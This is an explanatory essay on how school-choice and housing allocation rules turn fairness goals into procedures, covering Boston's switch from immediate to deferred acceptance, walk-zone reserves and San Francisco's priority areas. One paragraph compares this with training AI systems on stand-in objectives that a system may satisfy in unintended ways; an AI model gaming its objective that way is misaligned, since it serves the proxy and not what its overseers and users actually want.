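# What algorithmic allocation of public housing and school places teaches about specifying values

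## What it takes to write a fairness goal into an allocation rule

Many of the things public authorities hand out are scarce. A popular school has fewer seats than families who want them. A county homelessness service has far fewer supportive housing units (subsidised homes with help from support workers) than people who could use one. Social landlords, who let homes at below-market rents, also have too few homes. Each of these organisations follows a procedure to decide who gets the next place. The full procedure, including the data it uses, the order of its steps and its tie-breaks, is an *allocation rule*.

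The political theorist Jon Elster named the study of such procedures *local justice*. In *Local Justice* (1992), he compared how institutions choose students for college, patients for transplants, workers for layoffs and men for the army. The justice is local because each institution chooses its own principle for what it allocates, and nobody coordinates them. A person deals with many such institutions from childhood to old age and may lose at every one. Elster saw no mechanism for correcting the overall result. *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit* (Pies and Viebranz, 2007) quotes him at length on this point.

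### Why the places are not for sale

Societies usually allocate scarce goods by price, but what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the good. A family facing eviction may bid less for a flat than a comfortable household that would like a shorter commute. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2024), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, model a designer who cares about this, starting from the trade-off that giving goods away cheaply or free sacrifices some economic surplus but can improve equity. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, rationing can be the best policy when an extra unit of money is worth more to some participants than to others. Societies make this judgement separately for each good, and they don't all reach the same answer. Iran, for example, has a market in kidneys, as Das (2021) points out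 in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*.

Without prices, a designer also loses the information that bids carry. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) works out what the designer can still learn from applicants' choices alone. Suppose there are flats in the north and the south of a city. One applicant values them at 10 and 8, another at 5 and 4. Whatever menu of flats (or chances of a flat) the designer offers, these two people will choose alike, because every option is worth twice as much to the first. The designer can learn from choices how strongly someone prefers north to south, but not which of two people with the same relative tastes has the greater need for a home.

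A short waiting list for people who will take any suitable unit can partly solve this problem, since it steers homes towards those in greatest need if they tend to be the least choosy. Tokarski cites evidence that poorer applicants for affordable housing are less selective. The opposite could be true of specialised schools, where a strong preference for one programme could be a sign of a child's particular needs. Mostly, though, programmes assess need directly, using facts they can check, such as earnings and family size.

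### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a queue. A waiting list saves people the time they would spend standing in line, but officials can tamper with a list more easily than with a line of people who can see each other.

A lottery can give everyone the same chance at something that cannot be divided, but the chances need not be equal. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) describes Georgia's land lottery of 1832, in which orphans, veterans and heads of families got two draws instead of one.

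A points score adds up facts about each applicant, and the places go to the highest totals.

These three are enough when the places are interchangeable, or when applicants will take whatever comes. Because schools differ, many cities match children to them using two kinds of ranking. Alice's parents list Hill School first and Lake School second, and this list is her *preference*. Hill must admit siblings of current pupils before other children, so Bob, whose sister goes there, has a higher *priority* at Hill than Alice does. If Hill also sets aside ten of its forty seats for children from low-income homes, those ten seats are a *reserve*. Priority doesn't guarantee a seat, because the outcome also depends on where other children apply and what priority they have.

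Two more terms are useful for evaluating such a rule. Alice has *justified envy* if she ends up at Lake while Hill admits a child with lower priority than hers. If Bob got the seat, she may envy him, but the district can justify the decision to her parents by pointing to his priority. *Fairness and efficiency for probabilistic allocations with participation constraints* (2019) suggests that fear of litigation is one reason districts might care about being able to do this. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no applicant can gain by misreporting preferences. Under such a rule, Alice's parents would never do better by listing Lake first when they want Hill. The old Boston procedure, *immediate acceptance*, is not strategy-proof because a place given out in an early round is final. *Deferred acceptance*, which holds places provisionally until no applicant has anywhere left to apply, is strategy-proof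 for the families.

According to *Justifiable Priority Violations* (2026), deferred acceptance has become the benchmark because no other allocation that respects every priority is better for the students as a group. But it can still prevent two children from swapping schools when both want to, because the swap would violate a third child's priority. How much respecting priorities matters is itself a value judgment, and districts have not always given it much weight. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that when Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez looked at more than a dozen US school districts in 2003, none had a procedure that ruled out justified envy. Sönmez took this as a hint that districts could live without that guarantee, though they may simply not have noticed it was missing.

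Real allocation rules usually combine methods, such as points and lotteries. According to Elster's account from the 1980s, Israel ranked housing applicants by points for dependants and present housing. Applicants with many points then entered lotteries for the best homes, and the rest entered lotteries for the less attractive ones. West German medical schools made an applicant's chance of admission proportional to their points.

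### From "greatest need" to a working procedure

A county that wants its supportive housing to "help those in greatest need" has already chosen among rival goals. Das, following Elster, distinguishes three: helping the person who is worst off, the person who would end up best off, or the person who would gain the most. Suppose that, on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10, a home would lift Ann from 1 to 3, Ben from 3 to 8 and Cal from 7 to 9. Under the first goal the home goes to Ann, under the second to Cal, and under the third to Ben. Homelessness services in most of the United States roughly follow the first, and battlefield medicine the third. One objection to choosing Ann is that the same home would do Ben more good. Das responds, in the case of organ transplants, that people who saw doctors pass over the sickest would feel that they too could be abandoned, and that this feeling is itself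 harmful.

Legislatures, ministries and boards usually decide on the goal and state it in words. Elster calls them first-order authorities, to distinguish them from the officials who carry out the allocation and from the applicants. Turning the goal into an allocation rule involves more people.

The county must specify who may apply, including whether someone sleeping on a friend's sofa counts as homeless and whether someone who arrived last month is eligible. Lawmakers and funders mostly decide whose need the programme is responsible for. Criteria that look neutral should be checked at this stage, because they can be a way to exclude a particular group. In the 1920s Yale began to seek "geographical diversity" among its students. Pies and Viebranz relay Elster's explanation that this was a way to take fewer applicants from New York, many of whom were Jewish.

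Then somebody has to measure need, which can only be inferred from other things. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the social science term *construct* for something like this. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the policy is meant to address, as nights spent in a shelter might for need. Their clearest example comes from US health care, where hospitals wanted to offer extra support to the patients with the greatest care needs. Many used models that predicted the cost of each patient's care, but people with poor access to care have lower costs than equally ill people with better access. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

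Choosing a proxy for need means judging which parts of need will count and whose need may go unrecorded. This choice often falls to technical staff, who may not see it as a judgement. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months that one of them spent in a company's data science team. A subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of would-be borrowers with poor credit wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff first took quality to mean that a dealer would finance the person. They had little data on dealers' decisions, so they turned to credit scores, and since their scores came as overlapping ranges, they settled on whether the score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The first version would have sent nearly every borrower to the dealer most likely to lend, while the last might have kept people below 500 from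 reaching any dealer. The staff changed the definition because of the data they had and the price of getting more, and nobody on the project explicitly debated the ethics of the change. This is one commercial team, and its project failed, but the researchers report similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects. *FairTargetSim* (2024) argues that managers outside the technical work often do not know that the choice of target matters, which leaves them poorly placed to object.

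When a rule uses several measures, someone must decide how much each one counts. A typical score has the form *ax + by*, where *x* might be years of homelessness, *y* the number of children, and *a* and *b* the points for each. These weights determine how much of one hardship makes up for another. Under this formula, the tenth child adds as many points as the first. Elster observed that anyone who thinks the first child makes a bigger difference needs a multiplicative formula, such as *x* to the power *a* times *y* to the power 1 − *a*. Outside experts or vendors often propose the weights, and local officials adopt them. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023), a study of housing in Los Angeles, criticizes the prevailing score for using weights and cutoffs that were not based on data about what happened to people afterwards.

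The order in which staff fill places can change who gets one, though it looks like a clerical detail. Say the county has four homes, two of them reserved for people fleeing domestic violence, and its ranked list runs survivor, other, survivor, other, survivor. If staff fill the reserved homes first, the first two survivors take those and the two other applicants take the open homes. If they fill the open homes first, one survivor gets an open home and two more get the reserved ones, so three survivors are housed instead of two. The order determines whether the reserve guarantees survivors a minimum or adds to what they would have got anyway, and that decision can easily fall to whoever configures the software.

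An allocation rule also has to break ties. Doing so by lottery implies that no remaining difference between the applicants should count, and the coarser the score, the more homes are allocated by lottery. Elster thinks institutions use lotteries less than they should because people dislike admitting that they have no reasons left for choosing one person over another. Administrators can also run a lottery badly. In the 1940 US draft lottery, serial numbers went up to 9,000, but no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. A jury lottery in Atlantic City used a list of 180,000 names for an area with 130,000 people of the right age, so almost 40 percent of them had two chances of being picked.

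Finally, someone may have the power to override the result. Elster found that institutions often pair a points system with some discretion for cases that do not fit it. They must then decide how far to trust a caseworker's judgement. Das recalls the Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s who would get kidney dialysis and relied heavily on "social worth", which largely meant economic status. Elster argued that such scandals push institutions over time towards rules that leave officials no discretion and applicants no room to manipulate. Those rules are also the least able to allow for the unusual case that everyone would agree deserves help.

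### Three ways to fail

Some rules are effective at achieving the wrong goal. Passi and Barocas describe US universities that calculate how small a discount will attract each applicant. By one estimate, giving four wealthier students $5,000 discounts brings in $240,000 more over four years than giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship. A more accurate model would make this problem worse, so the fix has to come from whoever sets the goal.

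Other rules state a defensible goal but measure or execute it badly. Care costs are an example of bad measurement. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of bad execution, the UK's Universal Credit benefit, which counted a claimant's income over a rolling month. Someone who got £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and so lost benefit. Testing can catch failures like these. One test is whether the same person gets the same score when nothing about them has changed. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Other tests examine whether the score predicts what it should, and what happens to people once an office starts acting on it.

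These failures can be hard to tell apart. When critics and the makers of COMPAS, a score for defendants' risk of reoffending, argued over whether it was fair to Black defendants, each side had a statistic to support its position. Jacobs and Wallach contend that the two statistics reflected different ideas of fairness, so better measurement could not have settled the dispute. They want such disputes argued openly as disputes about values, because the people a system affects most are the least likely to follow them in mathematical form.

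The third failure begins when people respond to the rule. Roth (1993), in a review of *Local Justice*, reports that US doctors had begun to put fetuses on the waiting list for transplants, because time on the list earned priority. This was *gaming*, which means changing what one reports or does to score better without having a stronger claim. Waiting time was a tolerable proxy for need for most patients, because their health worsened as they waited. It was a bad proxy for many fetuses with a failing organ, because they do not begin to suffer from it until birth. Strategy-proofness would not have helped, since it only removes the gain from misreporting preferences. Das points to work on auditing applicants' answers after the fact as a way to address false statements about themselves.

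People who write objectives for AI systems face the same difficulties. They want a system to be helpful or honest but can't measure either directly, so they train it on a stand-in, which it may satisfy in ways they did not intend. Some already use the same tools. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), for example, uses Jacobs and Wallach's tests to examine language models as judges. Housing offices and school districts have dealt with these difficulties for much longer, under written rules, with applicants who had strong reasons to find the flaws and sometimes went to court over them.

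## Boston, 1999 to 2005: parents who gamed the ranking of schools

From 1999 to 2005, Boston used immediate acceptance to assign children to its public schools. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes how it worked. Each spring, families with a child entering kindergarten or grades 1, 6 or 9 listed up to five schools in order. The district had already set the priorities. Children with a guaranteed seat came first, then siblings of current pupils. Living nearby raised a child's priority for half of the seats, and a lottery number broke ties. Schools had no say, so the only people making decisions were parents, who chose which schools to list and in what order.

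### The two procedures, round by round

Immediate acceptance assigns seats in rounds. In the first round, each school considers only the children who listed it first and permanently admits them in order of priority until it runs out of seats. In the second round, children who still have no place apply to the school they listed second, which fills any remaining seats in the same way. The rounds continue to the end of the lists. In Boston, a child who got none of the listed schools went to the nearest school with space.

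Deferred acceptance starts in the same way, but a school only holds its first applicants provisionally. A child without a place applies to the next school on their list. That school compares the newcomer with the children it is holding, keeps those with the highest priority and releases the rest, regardless of who applied earlier or listed the school higher. Released children continue down their own lists. When no child has anywhere left to apply, the provisional places become final.

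Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 both prefer A, then B, then C. Student 3 prefers B, then C, then A. At A, student 2 has the highest priority, followed by 1 and then 3. At B, the priority order is 1, 2, 3.

Under immediate acceptance with truthful lists, students 1 and 2 apply to A in the first round and student 3 applies to B. A admits student 2, and B admits student 3, its only applicant. In the second round student 1 applies to B and finds it full, so in the third she goes to C, her last choice. She has justified envy, because student 3 holds the seat at B with a lower priority than hers. Her parents could have prevented this by listing B first. She and student 3 would then both have applied to B in the first round, B would have admitted her, and student 3 would have gone to C.

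Under deferred acceptance, A holds student 2 and B holds student 3 after the first round. Student 1 then applies to B. She has higher priority there than student 3, so B holds her instead. Student 3 then applies to C, which has a free seat, and the process ends.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance, everyone truthful | C | A | B |
| Immediate acceptance, student 1 lists B first | B | A | C |
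| Deferred acceptance, everyone truthful | B | A | C |

Student 1's parents had to misreport their preferences to get her a seat at B, where she had the highest priority. Under deferred acceptance, she gets that seat when they rank the schools truthfully, because applying to A first doesn't reduce her chance of getting into B.

Student 3, who always lists schools truthfully, does worse under deferred acceptance if the others are truthful too. She gets her second choice instead of her first, and the number of students who get their first choice falls from two under immediate acceptance to one. Districts like to publish the share of students who get their first choice. In 2001–02, 78% of Boston's kindergarten applicants got the school they had listed first, as did 77% of applicants for grade 6 and 86% for grade 9. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suspect that such numbers helped to make the procedure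 popular. But these percentages are based on the lists parents submitted, which may differ from their real preferences. If student 1's parents list B first, the district can still report that two of three students got their first choice, although only student 2 got the school she liked best.

### Advice on how to fill in the form

Boston's school guide for 2004 suggested that parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" (the district's quotation marks) should "consider choosing less popular schools". *Games of School Choice among Boston Students* (Ergin and Sönmez, 2003) reports that the placement office in Minneapolis, which used a similar procedure, told parents to list a true favourite first and to be "realistic" about the other two choices.

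At an introductory meeting in October 2003, the West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer organisation with about 180 members, recommended two strategies. Parents could make their first choice a school they liked that had room to spare, or they could gamble on a popular school and put a less popular one second for safety. Members used the group's email list to work out which choices were safe. In January 2005 one parent worried that the Philbrick school, which the family liked but did not live near, might have become too popular to list second. Another replied with an estimate of how many younger siblings would take seats that year, and mentioned two people who were listing the school first.

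Some of the parents who understood the system best disliked it most. At a public hearing in June 2005, a parent who had been through the process twelve times with four children described taking dozens of calls a year from other families and having to tell them "don't make your first choice your first choice".

Families who did not know this could fail to get a place at any school they listed. Ergin and Sönmez quote a lawsuit against the Boston School Committee on behalf of a boy called Nicholas, who applied to five kindergarten programmes in 1996, when the city still combined the procedure with racial quotas. He got into none of them. His third, fourth and fifth choices had filled with children who had guaranteed seats or had listed those programmes first. His mother later found an opening at his fourth choice by visiting the district's parent centre.

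### Counting the mistakes

The district invited the economists in October 2003, after the *Boston Globe* reported on the flaws in its procedure. Staff doubted at first that parents were misreporting their preferences. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the staff named the Lyndon. When asked whether every nearby family listed it first, the staff said of course not, because you couldn't get in there without priority.

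Gaming was harder to prove from records, because a family's list does not show what the family really wanted. The Lyndon had 50 seats. In 2001–02, 151 families listed it first and only 45 second. Parents who knew that listing a popular school second was useless would produce this pattern, but so might parents who either liked the Lyndon best or did not like it much.

The economists therefore looked for a choice that is a mistake whatever the family wants. A school is oversubscribed if more children list it first than it has seats. Under immediate acceptance, such a school fills up in the first round, so listing it second achieves nothing. Doing so also delays the child's application to the next school by a round, and other children may take the last seats there. In a later version of their paper, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues examined the lists of 15,135 students. Of these, 2,910 (19%) had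 listed oversubscribed schools both first and second. In that group, 782 students got none of the schools on their list, and 63 of those 782 would have got one if they had left out the second school.

Sixty-three students is about one in 240, which on its own is a weak reason to rebuild a city's admissions system. But it is a minimum, because it counts only one kind of mistake. In the earlier version, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues took 719 students who had listed at least two schools and got none, and checked whether each could have got one by deleting schools from the top of the list. They found that 490 could, most of them by deleting only the first. This probably overstates the harm, because parents did not know their child's lottery number when they filled in the form, so many would have been giving up a real chance at their favourite school. If they had all done it, they would also have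 competed with each other for places.

The economists also looked at students who had listed two oversubscribed schools at the top, had no priority at the first, got none of the schools they listed and still stayed in the public system. Their families probably had not been counting on a private school as a fallback. Of the 66 such children at kindergarten level, 60% were Black, compared with 40% of all applicants. At grade 6, 62% of the 249 such children were Black, compared with 48% of all applicants. The differences in family income, judged by who received subsidised lunches, were small. The 143 high school applicants in this group had priority at neighbourhood schools where on average 47% of pupils passed the state reading test, but they ended up at schools where 25% did.

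### Sincere and sophisticated families

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models a district with sincere families, who list their true preferences, and sophisticated families, who choose whichever list serves them best given what everyone else is doing. Pathak and Sönmez proved that immediate acceptance then produces the same results as if the district had rewritten its priorities to put a sincere child behind every sophisticated one at any school the sincere child does not list first. This applies even to sophisticated children who live further away or have no sibling at the school. Boston's procedure therefore gave strategic parents a priority that the School Committee had never voted for.

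Sophisticated families therefore do at least as well under immediate acceptance as under deferred acceptance, if they reach the equilibrium that is best for them. They also have nothing to gain from teaching other families the strategy. In the example, student 3 keeps her seat at B only while student 1's parents do not realise that they should list B first.

Pathak and Sönmez think this may explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group spoke against the reform at the June 2005 hearing and asked instead for more resources to help parents make an informed choice. That is a guess about motives, and some of the group's behaviour does not fit it, since anyone could join and outsiders could read its email archive.

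The theory also changes if families can move between districts. Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang (2024), in *Multi-District School Choice*, added a second district to the model and let some families choose between the two, as real families do by moving house or giving a false address. (A 2005 report estimated that 7.8% to 12% of high school students in Berkeley, California, lived elsewhere.) Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that a sophisticated family can then prefer its own district to use deferred acceptance, and can benefit when a sincere family learns to strategise. They concede that sophisticated families who prefer deferred acceptance may be rare.

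### Why Boston changed the rule

Superintendent Thomas Payzant recommended deferred acceptance in May 2005, and the School Committee adopted it unanimously on 20 July. He argued mainly that families should be able to list their true choices without hurting their chances of a place. He also wrote that a strategy-proof procedure "levels the playing field", because it does less harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. As far as Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues knew, no public body had previously treated strategy-proofness as a matter of fairness and equal access.

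Staff also had a practical reason. The city was debating whether to redraw its school zones, and to predict the effects, staff needed to know which schools parents wanted. They could not learn this from lists that parents had based partly on their chances of admission.

Boston had another strategy-proof option, *top trading cycles*, which a community taskforce had recommended after more than a year of meetings. It lets children trade priorities. If my child has priority at the school yours wants, and yours has priority at the school mine wants, they can swap, even if one of them takes a place from a third child with higher priority at that school. Payzant objected that a sibling's priority belongs to a particular child at a particular school and should not be traded. He also thought trading would be hard to explain and that parents might keep trying to game it.

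Switching to deferred acceptance would do little damage even if parents took years to trust it and kept submitting the same lists. Using the 2001–02 kindergarten lists, the economists calculated that it would give 73.7% of children their first-listed school, compared with 77.9% under immediate acceptance, but would leave 6.2% with no school from their list, compared with 8.7%.

### England and Chicago

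Chicago and England also turned against immediate acceptance. Economists had pressed for the change in Boston, but Pathak and Sönmez (2013), in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, knew of no such involvement in these two cases. This suggests that economists' enthusiasm alone does not explain Boston's decision.

In England the procedure was called "first preference first". Schools that used it gave priority to children whose parents had listed the school higher. According to the 2011 version of Pathak and Sönmez's paper, 47 local authorities had such a system in 2006, while 101 used "equal preference" systems, which ignored how high parents had listed a school when deciding whom to admit. The School Admissions Code of 2007 banned first preference first. Alan Johnson, then education secretary, said that it forced many parents "to play an 'admissions game' with their children's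 future".

In 2009, Chicago changed its admissions procedure halfway through a round. About 14,000 applicants were competing for 3,040 seats at nine selective high schools, which ranked everyone by the same composite score. Officials collected the lists, ran immediate acceptance and saw that some high-scoring children were getting nothing because of the order in which they had listed the schools. A student whose score was too low for Northside but good enough for Whitney Young, for example, could miss both by listing Northside first. "It's terrible," said Ron Huberman, the head of the school system. The district threw out the results before announcing them and asked everyone to submit a new list. Under the new procedure, the student with the highest score got their first choice, the next student got their favourite school that still had seats, and so on.

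Both reforms left some room for gaming, because officials capped the number of schools a family could list. Chicago considered only four. Newcastle, which had switched to deferred acceptance in 2005, allowed three and later four, out of 97 schools. A family that lists only popular schools may get none of them, so it has a reason to list a safe school in place of one it likes better. Chicago told applicants in a letter to rank schools honestly, and also to identify ones where they had a reasonable chance.

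Pathak and Sönmez call one rule more manipulable than another if someone can gain by misreporting their preferences in every situation where someone could under the other rule, and in some other situations too. They proved that, by this definition, the old procedures in England and Chicago were more manipulable than the capped ones that replaced them, and that letting families list more schools always makes a capped procedure less manipulable. Chicago raised its limit to six schools the following year.

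Gonczarowski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that immediate acceptance was still widely used, especially where no economist or computer scientist had redesigned the system.

### What immediate acceptance does better

Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, one of the economists who had advised Boston, later joined Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda in arguing that critics of immediate acceptance had overlooked what it reveals about how strongly families prefer a school. A ranking records only the order of a family's preferences, but under immediate acceptance, families also show some of the strength of those preferences through the risks they are willing to take.

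Suppose three families all prefer school A to B and B to C, each school has one seat, and a lottery breaks ties because nobody has priority. Two of the families care mostly about A and value the schools at 10, 2 and 0. The third likes B nearly as much as A and values them at 10, 8 and 0. Under deferred acceptance, all three list the schools truthfully and have a one-in-three chance of each, which is worth an average of 4 to each of the first two families and 6 to the third. Under immediate acceptance, the third family can list B first and be certain of getting it, which is worth 8. The other two then have an even chance of A or C, which is worth an average of 5 to each. All three families do better than under deferred acceptance, including the two that listed the schools truthfully.

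This result depends on everyone ranking the schools in the same order and nobody having priority. Boston had priorities, but many children shared the same one, and between 26% and 31% of children in the main entry grades got their seats with no priority. Pathak and Sönmez's model of sincere and sophisticated families makes the opposite simplification. It assumes that no children tie for priority at a school, so there is nothing for a lottery to decide.

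Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, studied large markets in which a lottery breaks all ties and families differ in their tastes. They proved that many sincere students do better under immediate acceptance and many others under deferred acceptance, and that the same is true of sophisticated students. Being sincere can even be an advantage if others know about it. When families in one neighbourhood always list their favourite school first, strategic families elsewhere have a reason to avoid competing for it.

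Estimates from real cities differ too. Babaioff and colleagues summarise studies of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Barcelona in which both kinds of family did better under immediate acceptance, and sophisticated families gained more. In Amsterdam, researchers found that students did better under deferred acceptance.

*Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* (He, 2015) uses data from a system with no school priorities, where parents tended to play too safe. Its estimate of how a switch to deferred acceptance would affect parents who always tell the truth changed between drafts. An earlier draft (He, 2012) estimated that these parents would gain, with 44.2% better off and 35.5% worse off. The 2017 revision estimates that an average truthful parent would lose by as much as if the journey to school became 8% longer, with a 27% chance of being better off and a 55% chance of being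 worse off. This estimate assumes that other parents keep making the mistakes visible in the data. If every parent is instead assumed to be either truthful or a perfect strategist, truthful parents gain on average as long as they make up less than 80% of the population. The revision also found no evidence that richer or better-educated parents were more skilled at strategising, which weakens the assumption that the game favours them everywhere.

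So it is not clear that deferred acceptance makes the average family, or even the average sincere family, better off. The better argument for it is that the district can justify turning a child away by pointing to another child with higher priority, as it can when student 3 loses B. Under immediate acceptance, student 1 loses B only because her parents filled in the form honestly.

### Misreporting when the truth is safe

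That argument works best if parents know that honesty is safe. In September 2005 Payzant drew up a list of points for them: they should not strategise, should ignore how popular a school was, and should list as many schools as possible, ideally more than six.

People do not always follow such advice. Babaioff and colleagues cite laboratory experiments going back more than a decade in which participants misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance, although they could not gain by it. Researchers have since studied this behaviour among new doctors applying for hospital training posts in the United States, and several teams reported it in college admissions between 2017 and 2020. Some of this will be harmless, since leaving out a school that would never have admitted you changes nothing. But an applicant who leaves out a school because they wrongly assume it is out of reach gives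 up a real chance of a place. Strategy-proofness does not prevent this mistake, although it does protect applicants from other people's tactics.

Pathak and Sönmez discovered that Seattle had adopted deferred acceptance in 1999, six years before Boston, with so little publicity that researchers did not hear about it for a decade. Even the president of the school board struggled to explain the procedure when lawyers asked about it in a court case, beginning "If I could I'd be the first" and ending by asking whether that was "clear as mud". In 2007 a parent obtained the computer code and confirmed what the procedure was. Two years later the district went back to immediate acceptance, over the objections of parents who pointed out that it would punish the naive. When Pathak and Sönmez asked members of the school committee why, one suggested that deferred acceptance had encouraged children to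 travel, because parents could freely list the schools they wanted. Under immediate acceptance, the member reasoned, parents would have to play safe and would be more likely to list their neighbourhood school, which would save the district money on transport.

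## Boston's walk zones and San Francisco's diversity rule: priorities that missed their purpose

Deferred acceptance, which Boston adopted in 2005, lets families rank schools in their true order of preference without hurting their chances. A city must still set priorities that decide who comes first at a popular school. Boston wrote a priority to keep some seats for children who lived nearby, and San Francisco wrote one to integrate its schools. Both cities learned years later that their priorities had achieved much less than people thought.

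### Half the seats in Boston

Until 1999, Boston considered race and ethnicity when it assigned children to schools, and it gave children living in a school's walk zone (within about a mile) priority for all of the school's seats. When the racial criteria ended, many people wanted to abandon school choice and return to neighbourhood schools. The School Committee kept choice and cut the walk-zone priority to half of each school's seats. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) quotes the official reasoning that priority for every seat could have left none for children from elsewhere, including those with no school within walking distance. The superintendent hoped that the even split would satisfy supporters of both neighbourhood schools and choice.

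At a popular school, neighbourhood children should then have got more than half of the seats, because half were reserved for them and they could also compete for the open half. But their share stayed at around 50%. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) traced this to the order in which the district filled the seats.

In their example, a school with 100 seats has 100 applicants from the walk zone and 100 from outside it. One lottery ranks all 200. Suppose 50 children from each group draw the best 100 numbers. With no reserve, the school admits those 100 children.

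If the school reserves 50 seats for the walk zone and fills them first, the 50 walk-zone children with the best numbers take them. The other 50 then compete with all the outsiders for the open seats, but they have poor numbers, because the walk-zone children with better ones already have places. The 50 outsiders with the best numbers take every open seat, and the school admits the same 100 children as it would have without a reserve.

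If the school fills the open seats first, the lottery gives 25 of them to each group. That leaves 75 walk-zone children, who have priority for the 50 reserved seats and take them all.

| | Walk-zone children admitted | Other children admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 50 | 50 |
| 50 seats reserved, filled first | 50 | 50 |
| 50 seats reserved, filled last | 75 | 25 |

When a school fills its reserved seats first, the walk-zone children still waiting for an open seat have worse lottery numbers than the outsiders, and there are half as many of them as outsiders. A second lottery for the open seats would fix only the difference in lottery numbers. In the example, walk-zone children would then win about 17 of the 50 open seats, for a total of 67.

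Boston filled its reserved seats first. To see how much this mattered, Dur and colleagues took the school rankings families submitted from 2009 to 2012 and reran the assignment under other rules. They could reasonably assume that families would have submitted the same rankings under those rules, because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof. Of 8,333 applicants for K1, one of the main entry grades, only 252 (3%) would have had a different result if the city had abolished the walk-zone priority. Extending the priority to every seat would have changed the result for 1,619 (19%).

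The shares of applicants who got a place at a school in their own walk zone were as follows:

| | No walk-zone priority | Boston's actual rule | Half reserved, filled last | Priority for every seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade K1 | 46.2% | 47.2% | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| Grade K2 | 47.2% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| Grade 6 | 39.1% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 44.5% |

In K1, filling the reserved seats last instead of first would have put 691 more children in walk-zone schools, about three-quarters of the difference between having no priority and having priority for every seat. A second lottery would have raised the K1 share only to 48.4%. Dur and colleagues also calculated that a reserve of between 5% and 10% of seats, filled last, would have produced Boston's actual results, so they describe the 50-50 compromise as closer to 10-90.

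Dur, Kominers, Pathak and Sönmez proved that reserving more seats for walk-zone children, or filling the reserved seats later, never reduces the number of those children a school admits. But it can reduce the total across a city. The 2013 version of their paper gives an example with four schools and eight children in which one extra reserved seat cuts the number of children in walk-zone schools from six to five. This can happen because a child who loses a seat at one school may take another child's seat at the next, and that child may then displace someone else. The Boston data showed no such effect.

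When a school fills its reserved seats first, the reserve only guarantees a minimum, and Boston's walk-zone children would have got about half the seats at popular schools without it. Many Indian engineering colleges instead fill the ordinary seats first. An applicant from a disadvantaged caste who qualifies for an ordinary seat takes one, which leaves the reserved seats for applicants who could not have got in otherwise.

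Boston's written policy made half the seats "subject to walk zone preference" and opened the rest to children from outside. It did not say how to treat a child who qualified for both kinds of seat, so it did not settle which of these two designs to use. Dur and colleagues are confident that the city did not intend to undermine its own reserve, and they say the size of the effect surprised them too. *Minimalist Market Design* dates the flaw to 2005, when Boston introduced deferred acceptance, and leaves open whether the old procedure also had it.

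### The debate of 2012 and 2013

In January 2012, Mayor Thomas Menino called for Boston to send children to schools closer to home. The district held more than 70 public meetings and heard from more than 3,000 parents. It first proposed dividing the city into 6, 9, 11 or 23 zones, or ending choice altogether. The aim was to reduce the number of outsiders competing for each school's seats.

Both sides saw the existing rule as a compromise that favoured neighbourhood children for half the seats. Supporters of neighbourhood schools felt the system still undervalued living nearby and were upset to learn that the reserve for these children had barely worked. Supporters of choice then asked the city either to keep filling the reserved seats first or to abolish the reserve, two options that would have led to nearly the same placements.

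The city could have kept the 50-50 split and filled the reserved seats last, which would have given neighbourhood families roughly what they thought they already had. In March 2013, Superintendent Carol Johnson instead proposed abolishing the walk-zone priority, arguing that it had not worked as intended and that a new system would still favour nearby schools by offering each family a menu of schools relatively close to home. The change took effect with placements for 2013–14. Finding the error did not settle which result the city should want, and people who had accepted the same sentence in 1999 turned out to disagree about that.

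Dur and colleagues concluded that a city should publish the order in which it fills places as well as the size of the reserve. That may not be enough, because people often misunderstand how reserves work. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020) gave 1,013 participants in a US survey panel choices about reserve systems and found widespread misunderstanding, which can lead people to support policies that serve their own interests badly. Economists have also looked for principles that would settle the order. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) points to recent work that derives an order from axioms about efficiency, though a city would still have to agree with the axioms.

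### San Francisco's priority areas

San Francisco's priority did give its holders an advantage, but the schools did not become more integrated.

Under the system that began in 2011, families could list any number of the city's 72 elementary schools, which offered 159 programmes between them. When a programme had too many applicants, siblings had first priority, followed by children living in the 20% of census tracts with the lowest test scores, which the district called CTIP1 areas, and then children from the school's own attendance area. A lottery broke ties. The district hoped that children from CTIP1 areas would use their priority to enter popular schools, making classrooms more mixed.

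The law stopped the district from using a child's own characteristics, such as race, so it used those of the child's neighbourhood as a proxy. In 2017, about 15% of kindergarten applicants qualified for the priority because of where they lived. The qualifying areas were home to 53% of the Black applicants, so the priority did not help nearly half of them.

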